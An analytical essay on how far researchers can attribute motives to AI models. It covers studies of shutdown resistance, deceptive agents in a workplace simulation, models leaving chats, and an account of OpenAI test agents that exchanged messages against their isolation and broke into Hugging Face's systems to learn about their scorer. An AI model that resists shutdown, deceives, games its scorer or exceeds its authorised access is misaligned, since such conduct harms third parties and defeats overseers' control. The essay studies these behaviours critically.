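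For predicting behaviour, the reply is persuasive as long as the character stays the same. If an actor played the same butler in every house and never dropped the part, we could predict what he would do from what the butler wanted. If he stole a family's silver, the harm to them would be real even though he was acting. But if a test gives the model a new part, such as a stock trader under pressure, we may learn about the trader and not about the assistant.

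### When a model is playing a part

Smith and colleagues looked for signs of role-play in MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty. One prompt casts the model as an agent who guards a secret facility under the White House and has an incident to hide. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so Smith and colleagues suspect it was treating the prompt as a writing exercise. When they asked Gemini who would likely write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real products.

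Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it could stop role-playing. After a MASK prompt, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. After a prompt that simply said it was Qwen, a rival model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues think the second prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. Obedience to the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini dropped the role more easily when the prompt told it to pretend to be Qwen. It is still somewhat unclear what the model was doing before anyone raised the subject, since asking whether a scene is realistic may make the model treat it as fiction.

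Behaviour can mislead without any intention to mislead, even when no one is playing a part. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may have learnt only that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by seeing whether the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it does, it has probably just learnt a response.

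Researchers who study animals can start with reasonable guesses about motives, such as food, safety and mating. Smith and colleagues point out that no comparable list exists for language models. This worsens the problem Bennett described for animals, because a researcher may have to infer both what a model wants and what it believes from the same few actions.

### Why models resist shutdown

Survival might seem to belong on any list of such drives. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that several leading models sometimes interfere with a shutdown mechanism in order to complete a task.

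This looks like avoidance, since the model acts before the shutdown happens. There are at least four explanations:

- Survival drive: the model values staying in operation for its own sake.
- Wish to finish the task: the model wants to complete its work, and a shutdown would prevent that.
- Unclear instructions: people have told the model both to do the task and to allow the shutdown, and it can't tell which comes first.
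- Role-play: the model treats the shutdown as part of a story or puzzle, and does what the story seems to require.

Clarifying the instructions helps to separate these explanations, especially in combination with two other changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Allowing shutdown clearly comes first | The same, but shutdown also means deletion | Shutdown comes after the task |
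|---|---|---|---|
| Survival drive | Some resistance | More resistance | Some resistance |
| Wish to finish the task | Less resistance, or none if the wish is weak | No further change | No resistance |
| Unclear instructions | No resistance | No resistance | No resistance |
| Role-play | Depends on the story | Perhaps more, since fictional machines often fight deletion | Depends on the story |

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried all three changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials in which they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and in all 1,000 in which they said it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 trials of each kind. When the shutdown came only after the task, none of the three models resisted it.

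With an earlier instruction to allow the shutdown that didn't say what took priority, Gemini complied immediately only 84% of the time. The other 16% included harmless actions such as looking around first. Stating the priority therefore made a real difference to compliance.

Finding no resistance in 1,000 trials is strong evidence against a survival drive as the main explanation in this setting, because a model with a powerful drive to survive should have shown some sign of it when threatened with deletion. The true rate of resistance could still be above zero. A model that resisted 0.3% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of never resisting in 1,000 trials.

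There could still be a weak drive that gives way to clear instructions. Gemini may also have disbelieved the threat. Its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the shutdown notice was a trick or the real puzzle. These doubts appeared in a third of the cases where Gemini did not comply and had no advance instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 89% of the cases where it did not comply despite having that instruction. This suggests that something like role-play contributed. However, these figures cover only the cases in which Gemini didn't comply. If the same doubts were just as common when it did comply, they would not explain the resistance.

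The original researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive. They and the Google DeepMind team agree that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. But the original researchers had also told models that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and not every model stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues report that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

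One of the original researchers added that a long enough search will find wording that removes almost any particular behaviour. A long search can also find wording that produces it, so it matters how hard each side looked. The original team says it found the resistance on about its second attempt. The Google DeepMind team tried the original team's clarified wording and found that it worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on the wording of the instructions.

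The two teams' views are therefore closer than they first appear. A model that wants to finish a task only because someone asked it to should comply when the same person says that something else matters more. So a model that complies after a clarification may have wanted to finish because of its instructions, or may have wanted only to follow instructions. The more useful question is whether training has also given the model a tendency to finish tasks even when nobody wants them finished.

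A test like Adams and Dickinson's could help show why a model resists shutdown. Partway through the task, researchers could tell the model that nobody needs the results any more, without saying anything new about the shutdown. If the model was resisting so that it could deliver the results, it should stop. Continued resistance would suggest either something closer to a habit of finishing or a survival drive. A shutdown scheduled for after the task could help distinguish these two explanations, because only a survival drive predicts that the model would resist it.

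Some people who worry about the risks of AI think the distinction matters less than it seems. Almost any goal is easier to reach if one stays in operation, so a model could find a new reason to avoid shutdown in every conversation without any lasting wish to survive. Others answer that if the reason comes from the instructions, people can remove it by adding a sentence to them, which would not work against a goal that the model brought to every conversation. They are right about Gemini in the Google DeepMind trials, but other models kept resisting despite explicit instructions, so people should not rely on this view everywhere.

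### Models that leave the conversation

A model that ends a conversation might give better evidence of a preference, since leaving doesn't help it finish anything. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models the option to leave, or "bail". The models did so between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers offered the option.

Researchers tested three ways of letting a language model leave a conversation. The model could call a software tool, write a particular phrase, or answer an inserted message that asked whether it wanted to leave. For a wide range of models, how often they left varied substantially with the method. In a post about the work, *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, the researchers explain that they had expected the method and wording to make little difference, because models often leave conversations about harm, and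 an aversion to harm seemed likely to go deeper than, for instance, a preference for one type of task.

The variation shows that no single rate measures how much a model wants to leave, though the model may still have a preference. More guests will leave a party early if the host asks whether they would like to go than if they have to bring it up themselves, and some of them do want to go home. A better test would be whether a model leaves the same kinds of conversation under all three methods, even if it leaves more often under one. If the inserted message led it to leave conversations about violence and the tool led it to leave conversations about spreadsheets, we would have little reason to attribute both to one aversion.

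*What Drives LLM Bail* gives good evidence that leaving has partly separate causes from refusal, which developers train into models directly. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler features. Changing the strength of one feature changed how readily the model left but barely affected whether it refused requests. Changing a different direction in the model's activity affected refusals, with little effect on leaving.

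The study began with the question of whether models leave because they feel discomfort, but a separate cause could be many things other than discomfort. The study reports that the act of explaining drives models to leave. If so, a model's explanation of why it wants to leave may help cause it to leave, and we shouldn't treat the explanation as only a report of a wish the model already had.

### Three kinds of evidence

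Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a way of keeping such claims apart. They are concerned with research that describes failures of AI systems in human terms, such as deception and self-preservation, and they distinguish three levels of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence shows what a model does. It supports claims of the form "in this setting, by this way of judging, the behaviour occurs this often".
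- Functional evidence shows what the behaviour leads to. For instance, a model's false statements may reliably mislead real users, across different wordings and situations.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs. It requires changing the supposed cause, seeing the predicted effect, and testing other explanations.

A study does not have to pass through the levels in order. For example, researchers can establish a narrow cause without showing that the behaviour harms anyone. The levels matter because researchers who use a word such as "self-preservation" are making a claim about why a model did something, when their experiment may show only what it did. In that case, Gupta and colleagues recommend weakening the claim.

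At the third level, the cause may be a mechanism inside the model or something in the training or the prompt, so the definition is broader than the level's name suggests. It also covers behaviour that continues to fit one objective when the incentives change, so an experiment like Adams and Dickinson's would qualify even if it did not probe the model's internals. The Google DeepMind experiments likewise give causal evidence that unclear priorities produced resistance in the models tested, but they are not enough to show how a model represents those priorities.

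Even the first level is harder to reach than it looks. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually measure this by having another language model score the answers. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in different ways, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model was the judge and whether an answer exactly at the threshold counted.

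The choice of threshold can greatly change the reported rate of misalignment if many answers score exactly at the threshold. Suppose one group counts answers scoring below 30 out of 100 as misaligned, and another also counts those scoring exactly 30. If the judge tends to give round scores, many answers may score exactly 30, and the two groups could report rates of 4% and 12% for models that gave identical answers.

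In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained two copies of Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual material, one on examples expressing unpopular tastes in art and design and the other on examples about excrement. Afterwards, 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and 4.52% of the second's. A rate of 5% in a model trained on insecure code would therefore not show that the insecurity was responsible, since any odd material might have had the same effect. A rate of 30% would be harder to explain this way. To tell how much of the 5.88% and 4.52% came from the training, we would also need to know how the model scored before it.

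Researchers who look inside the model can make such mistakes too. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes for deception on text that was false but not deceptive, such as sarcasm or an actor rehearsing a line. The probes often classified it as deceptive. They had presumably learnt to detect features that usually accompany deception, such as falsehood or a villainous tone, rather than an intention to deceive.

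A practical objection to asking for stronger evidence is that it can delay action. Governments put off regulating tobacco and fossil fuels for years while people called for more research, and if scheming could be catastrophic, waiting for certainty about its causes would be reckless. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model or investigating it further. They object only to describing uncertain evidence as if it were settled. We can act on uncertain evidence without claiming to know the cause, as we do when a stranger's dog growls at a child and we move the child away without first finding out whether the dog is angry, frightened or playing.

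### Forecasting the second half of a run

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, respond to Summerfield's and Gupta's criticisms. They defend human-like vocabulary on Dennett's grounds, without claiming that an agent's mental states are like a person's. They say that a hypothesis about an agent's goal, formed from the first half of a run, lets one forecast the second half "far better than without this hypothesis", and that this usually holds in their experiments.

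In the experiments, AI agents represent four employees who must divide two tasks among themselves. Alice and Carol have each told a colleague in confidence that they don't want to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them must take the task that Bob is on. Their agents can read these messages but have instructions not to reveal private matters, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent can keep its employee away from Bob, protect her confidence and be honest by refusing to explain, but then the work will probably go unassigned.

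Taraz and colleagues ran this test on seven models that anyone can download, with 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to get the task without Bob. Forty-one of them made false claims, for example about how well prepared Alice was, and another 66 misled the others by presenting a true consideration as the real reason. Nobody had told them to lie or mislead. When the researchers added an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf, the share of agents making false claims stayed at about three in ten. A clear instruction didn't have the effect here that it had on shutdown. It may have left the agents' main difficulty in place, since they still had to keep a secret while securing the task.

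The paper defines deception by what an agent systematically leads others to believe, without requiring intent, so these counts are behavioural evidence in Gupta's sense. The main text doesn't report a test of the separate claim about forecasting, such as forecasting the second half of a run with and without the supposed goal and comparing the results.

Such a comparison would need a good rival prediction, as in the example of the mouse and the cheese. In 65 runs, Alice's and Carol's agents both chose the task without Bob, and in 11 of those runs one of them gave way and the work was assigned. Someone who knew nothing about Bob and predicted that each agent would stick to its chosen task would have been right about roughly 119 of the 130 agents, or 92%. Knowing the goal can't improve much on that, though it could still help predict other things, such as which reasons the agents would give.

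Another of the paper's experiments gives better support than the forecasting argument for ascribing a goal to the agent. Alice wanted to avoid Bob, and a colleague asked her for a meeting at the only time when Bob was free. Her agent could accept the meeting and then say that she was unavailable, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually asked the colleague to move the meeting. Changing what Alice wanted changed how agents handled the same request, as we would expect if they were acting on a goal.

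The word "deceptive" is less useful for prediction. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement, while every agent running on Kimi K3 made at least one. The order reversed in the second experiment, which supplied the ready-made excuse, and Kimi K3 rarely used the excuse. Stricter instructions about secrecy in that experiment may partly explain the change. Labelling one model honest and the other deceptive after the first experiment would have led to bad predictions about the second.

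A proper test of the forecasting claim could stop each run halfway and change something that matters only if the agent has the goal. For example, another engineer could replace Bob while he is on leave. If Alice's agent wants to keep her away from Bob, it should now be willing to give up the task it has been defending and take the other, which she is better prepared for, whereas an agent that has merely been holding on to the task it first claimed should keep defending it.

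## The dispute over the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators and commentators had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, because the test had not been designed as an experiment on motives and so had no comparison group of agents with a different goal or different information.

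### The scorer or the answers

Researchers from two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a program by exploiting a particular weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to work out the codes directly. But they had read a paper about the test, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its code. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer checked only the code itself, so the agents could have passed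 at once.

This is the best evidence for the investigators' claim. An agent that already has the code gains nothing by stealing it. It might still want a record of somebody solving the task in the permitted way. But many of the agents were confident that their task had no such solution. Given that belief, they mainly lacked information about the scorer.

The agents' written reasons separate the two motives less clearly. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so at least 86 had both. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Even this division is uncertain, because an agent might want another agent's records either to copy a solution or to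 find out how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check the labels carefully.

Later events give some further support. One agent, which had assigned work to many others, hoped Hugging Face's systems were also running the test programs. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to check found no connection. Overall activity on the attack also fell after it had produced nothing useful about the scorer. But that decline is hard to interpret, because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside had shut them down.

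Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their work. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, and relied on copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could easily make an agent's stated reason look like its real one. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. The investigators could not question the other, unreleased model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. In the terms that Gupta and colleagues propose, the investigators had behavioural evidence for a claim about causes.

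One could test the claim by giving new agents the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed copy of the test, and telling half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the code. An agent in that half that wanted information about the scorer in order to pass should hand in its code and stop. If it believed what it was told but kept trying to break into things, we would need another explanation, such as a trained habit of persisting.

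### What the agents wrote about themselves

One agent wrote "Sacrifice rational" when it considered ending its own run to gain information for the others. People write similar lines for characters in war films, so a model that learnt to write from people could produce this one whether or not anything like that reason was guiding it.

The 97 agents that mentioned the scorer are not independent sources of evidence. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and they had been reading one another's messages. If the first few wrote that the scorer was worth investigating, the rest might have repeated it.

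Still, what an agent writes can affect what it does next, because the model reads its own earlier words as it continues. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in a commentary written with AI assistance, suggests testing this by changing the written reasoning, keeping everything else as nearly the same as possible, and seeing whether the agent acts differently. He also describes a case from OpenAI's report in which an agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and harmful. When another agent posted "GO", the first took this as authorisation and proceeded. The message may well have changed the agent's decision, but over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, so this one might have done so anyway.

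Some of the agents' written reasons were much better predictors of their actions than others. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. According to Wijk and colleagues, such doubts rarely limited what the agents did, though one decided not to take part in the attack. Anyone relying on these doubts would have predicted far more refusals than there were. The concern about the scorer, however, fits what the agents spent days doing. We therefore have more reason to attribute that concern to them than to attribute the doubts, although they expressed both in equally human language.

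In another case the reasoning and the behaviour match more closely. An agent proposed an experiment that would let the others learn something about the scorer but might spoil the agent's own result. When its turn came, it estimated the risk, decided that the benefit was too small, and removed the experiment minutes before handing in its work. One would expect this from an agent that wanted to pass its own test, but not from one with a general wish to help the group.

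### Words that explain and words that decorate

In an essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three "civilizations" of agents, and compared two of the leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. When critics accused him of anthropomorphism, he added a defence to the essay. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes this defence, in which he saw no value in refusing to use the language of intention and motivation for behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

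The agents' mistake about the scorer supports him. They went on working for days after they had codes that the real scorer would have accepted, so an explanation of the extra work has to mention the strict scorer they wrongly took it to be. One could avoid the word "belief" by saying that their notes and internal activity represented a strict scorer. But such a representation can still be false and still guides behaviour towards a result, so the new wording keeps most of what "belief" contributed.

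Some of his critics also end up talking about goals. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, prefers OpenAI's less dramatic explanation, which cites unauthorised communication, extreme persistence and "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. But calling the agents persistent implies that they were pursuing something. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* denies that the agents were ambitious or loyal, but still explains their behaviour by its purpose, saying that they were using their budget "in service of the goal they were tasked to pursue".

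Patel's argument does not justify the feelings he attributes to the agents. He writes that they became giddy with excitement and that hours of failure probably felt to them like a week, but we can explain everything they did without supposing either. Rao thinks the mistake here is to take details from a good comparison when there is no evidence for them. One agent passed its notes to another before its budget ran out, which resembles an inheritance, but it doesn't follow that the first agent died. The word "died" could also lead to bad predictions. We would expect a creature that fears death to resist being stopped, yet some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs.

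The word "sacrifice" is harder to justify, because many of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. Patel replies by citing an agent that was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but did so for the sake of the others. But that agent also wrote that its own earlier error had made its run less valuable, so it gave something up, but less than "sacrifice" suggests.

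Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with Patel's research but took no part in the investigation, says in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* that it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without anthropomorphic language. He uses it himself when he compares earlier models to students who cheat by looking at an answer sheet, and these agents to a whole class that gets together to break into the teacher's office. The investigators' phrase "self-risking experiments" shows that there is sometimes a plainer alternative to "sacrifice", but they too write of excitement and altruism.

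Mallen is probably right that it is hard to describe what the agents did without using the language of motives, but we can learn little about the agents from that difficulty. Heider and Simmel also needed such language to describe the movements of triangles they knew were cardboard.

### Water on a slope

The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote the best-known criticism, and Marcus (2026) reprints most of it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth says that agents don't want, think or assume anything, and that they simply follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope".

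If this means only that physical causes determine every step an agent takes, the same is presumably true of people. The comparison would then repeat the exclusion argument and show that nobody has ever had a motive, which Seth surely doesn't intend.

He may mean instead that agents respond to their surroundings as simply as water does. But the agents looked for information about the scorer, and did a great deal of unnecessary work because they were mistaken about it. Water that reaches a dam just collects behind it; it doesn't look for information about the dam, and it can't take a longer route because it is mistaken about the dam's height. And nobody had written code that told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions were to use only the weakness they had been given, and training had shaped how they responded when that was impossible.

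Seth also says that agents can't truly sacrifice themselves because they are neither conscious nor alive. Unlike the comparison with water, this reason would distinguish agents from people. But it depends on the premise that only a conscious or living thing can act for the sake of a result. Seth may hold that view, but the comparison doesn't support it.

He rightly warns that we may misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and the warning applies to his own description as well as to Patel's. Someone who expects agents to behave like water will not expect them to look for a way around an obstacle.

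### Training, money and blame

Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, thinks that describing the model as wanting something directs attention to the wrong problem. He says the model did not want to escape and that we should "follow the money". In his view, AI companies are in a race, so they have a strong incentive to neglect anything that slows them down, including security. According to Axios, he also says the agents were solving the problem their developers had repeatedly trained them to do well on.

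Catalini's point about the race explains why OpenAI might have left its systems open to such an incident, while the agents' motives are meant to explain what the agents did once the systems were open. Neither explanation refutes the other, just as explaining why a door was left unlocked doesn't refute an explanation of why the burglar wanted the silver.

The point about training is compatible with a motive, though it comes closer to competing with one. Patel himself reports that OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents and to be highly persistent, and that its training had in effect rewarded it for using an earlier message board. This could explain why the agents cooperated and didn't give up, but not why hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face on 11 July after working on other things the day before. To explain that, we need to know that some of them had just found a way in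 and that they hoped to learn something useful there. Similarly, natural selection may explain why snails have a withdrawal reflex, but to explain why a snail pulled in its horn at a particular moment, we need to know that something touched it.

Catalini's own phrase, "solving the problem", also attributes a goal to the agents, but he rejects the suggestion that they had a goal of their own, such as escaping. Rao similarly thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves how to pass the test, but that nobody has shown they invented an independent ultimate goal. The investigators' claim about the scorer fits this well, since information about the scorer was useful for passing.

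Several critics object mainly that talk of motives excuses OpenAI. Olson says the company noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them, and that the drama of Patel's account distracts from this. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, answers that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, we could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns had motives.

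Goedecke is right that a motive is not an excuse, but interns are an awkward comparison because they can share the blame. They can lose their jobs or go to prison, and a company may defend itself by saying that they disobeyed. If part of the blame is put on an AI agent, nobody bears that part. A dog is a better comparison. Suppose a farmer knows his dog likes chasing sheep but leaves the gate open, and the dog kills some. The dog's motive makes the farmer more to blame, not less, because he knew about it and could have shut the gate. Similarly, a developer that trains agents to persist, gives them impossible tasks and doesn't watch them closely is more to blame if their behaviour was predictable.

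Readers of a dramatic account may still blame OpenAI less than they should. One could test this by giving some readers Patel's version and others a technical one, then asking both groups who was at fault. Patel does criticize OpenAI in his essay, calling its scorer lazy and complaining that nobody independent has investigated the agents' later attack on the company's own systems. Even if his language did mislead readers about blame, that would be a reason to choose other words in public, but not evidence that the agents had no goal.

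### What a human-like model would have forecast

Goedecke relies on prediction. He contrasts treating AIs as broadly human-like with treating them as "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for programs that merely recombine the text they have learnt from. He says that the first view readily explains four things about the attack:

- Agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves for the greater good.
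- Agents worked on things that helped the group but brought them no immediate benefit.
- Some agents planned while others carried out the plans.
- Some agents argued or refused to cooperate.

All this is an explanation after the event. The last item shows the problem, because a theory that counts both cooperation and refusal as successes does not predict either. People also hoard information, betray their friends and call the police. If the agents had done any of these things, someone could have said that they were acting just like people.

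Goedecke claims that people who see AIs as human-like arguably predicted coordinated and self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009. They deserve some credit for forecasting that such agents would exist one day, and their forecast was more accurate than the view that capable agents were a joke. But it wasn't about this model in this test. Goedecke concedes in a footnote that how capable AI becomes is plausibly independent of how human-like it is, so people who correctly predicted AI's capabilities weren't necessarily right that it is human-like.

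The agents behaved differently from how many of us would have expected people to behave in two ways. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the hacking or cheating, and found between three and six, none of which did so. Among 1,200 people who knew they were committing a crime, we would expect someone to report it. The agents also seldom seemed to take advantage of others' work without contributing, which is a common problem in large human groups.

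Both facts fit better with training in teamwork, which one researcher consulted by the investigators mentioned as a possible explanation. Rao adds others, including imitation of a role, a general tendency to be helpful, and ordinary reciprocity. Goedecke might say that a system that behaves this way because it learnt from people is human-like by definition. He does say that anybody who expects a stochastic parrot to act as people do already agrees with him. But if the human-like view includes every way a system could learn from human text, it can't be a better explanation than a rival view that attributes the behaviour to what the system learnt.

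To compare the views fairly, researchers would have to write down what each one predicts before running a new test. For example, they could tell the agents that only the first to finish will pass. If agents are like people competing for a prize, many should stop sharing what they find. If training has given them a fixed habit of teamwork, they should share about as much as before.

Goedecke also says that it is more useful to describe a chess program as trying to protect its king than as multiplying numbers. This is Dennett's point about the intentional stance, and it is a good one. But a chess program isn't much like a person, so the example supports attributing a goal to the agents but not the claim that they resemble us. For most practical purposes, knowing the goal is enough. Someone who knew only that the agents would try hard to pass, and would look for other routes if the permitted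 one failed, would have had good reason to watch them more closely.

### Wanting without feeling

The participants often argued about motives and consciousness as if they were the same subject. Gizmodo presented the dispute as a debate about whether AI could be conscious. Seth's list of Patel's errors includes both "giddy with excitement", which attributes a feeling, and "assumed", which doesn't necessarily attribute one. Patel had encouraged this confusion by mixing both kinds of description throughout his story.

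Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, distinguishes three objections to describing AI in human terms. Critics say that it goes beyond the evidence, that it diverts responsibility from companies, or that it prepares the public to grant AI systems a moral standing they haven't earned. Only the first objection could show that the agents lacked the motives people attributed to them. The other two concern the effects such descriptions may have.

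The third objection is Seth's worry that talk of agents dying will encourage calls for AI rights. If agents can't suffer, it would be a mistake to give them rights on the grounds that they can. But this is no reason to doubt that they attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, and proof of that motive wouldn't show that stopping them had harmed them.

For part of his essay, Goedecke separates wanting from consciousness, arguing that saying an agent wanted something doesn't imply that it was conscious. His example is Hamlet, who wants justice although he is only words on a page. Hamlet is a poor example because his wants don't cause anything outside the play, whereas the agents broke into real computers. The artificial rat that stores what a lever does and what a pellet is worth would be a better example. It changes what it does when the pellet loses its value, and few people would think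 it feels anything.

Goedecke adds that it isn't obvious that AIs lack consciousness. That may be true, but his argument about prediction doesn't depend on it. When one agent found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" Even if it felt nothing, we could test whether it wanted to know about the scorer by telling it that the scorer checked only the code and seeing what it did next.
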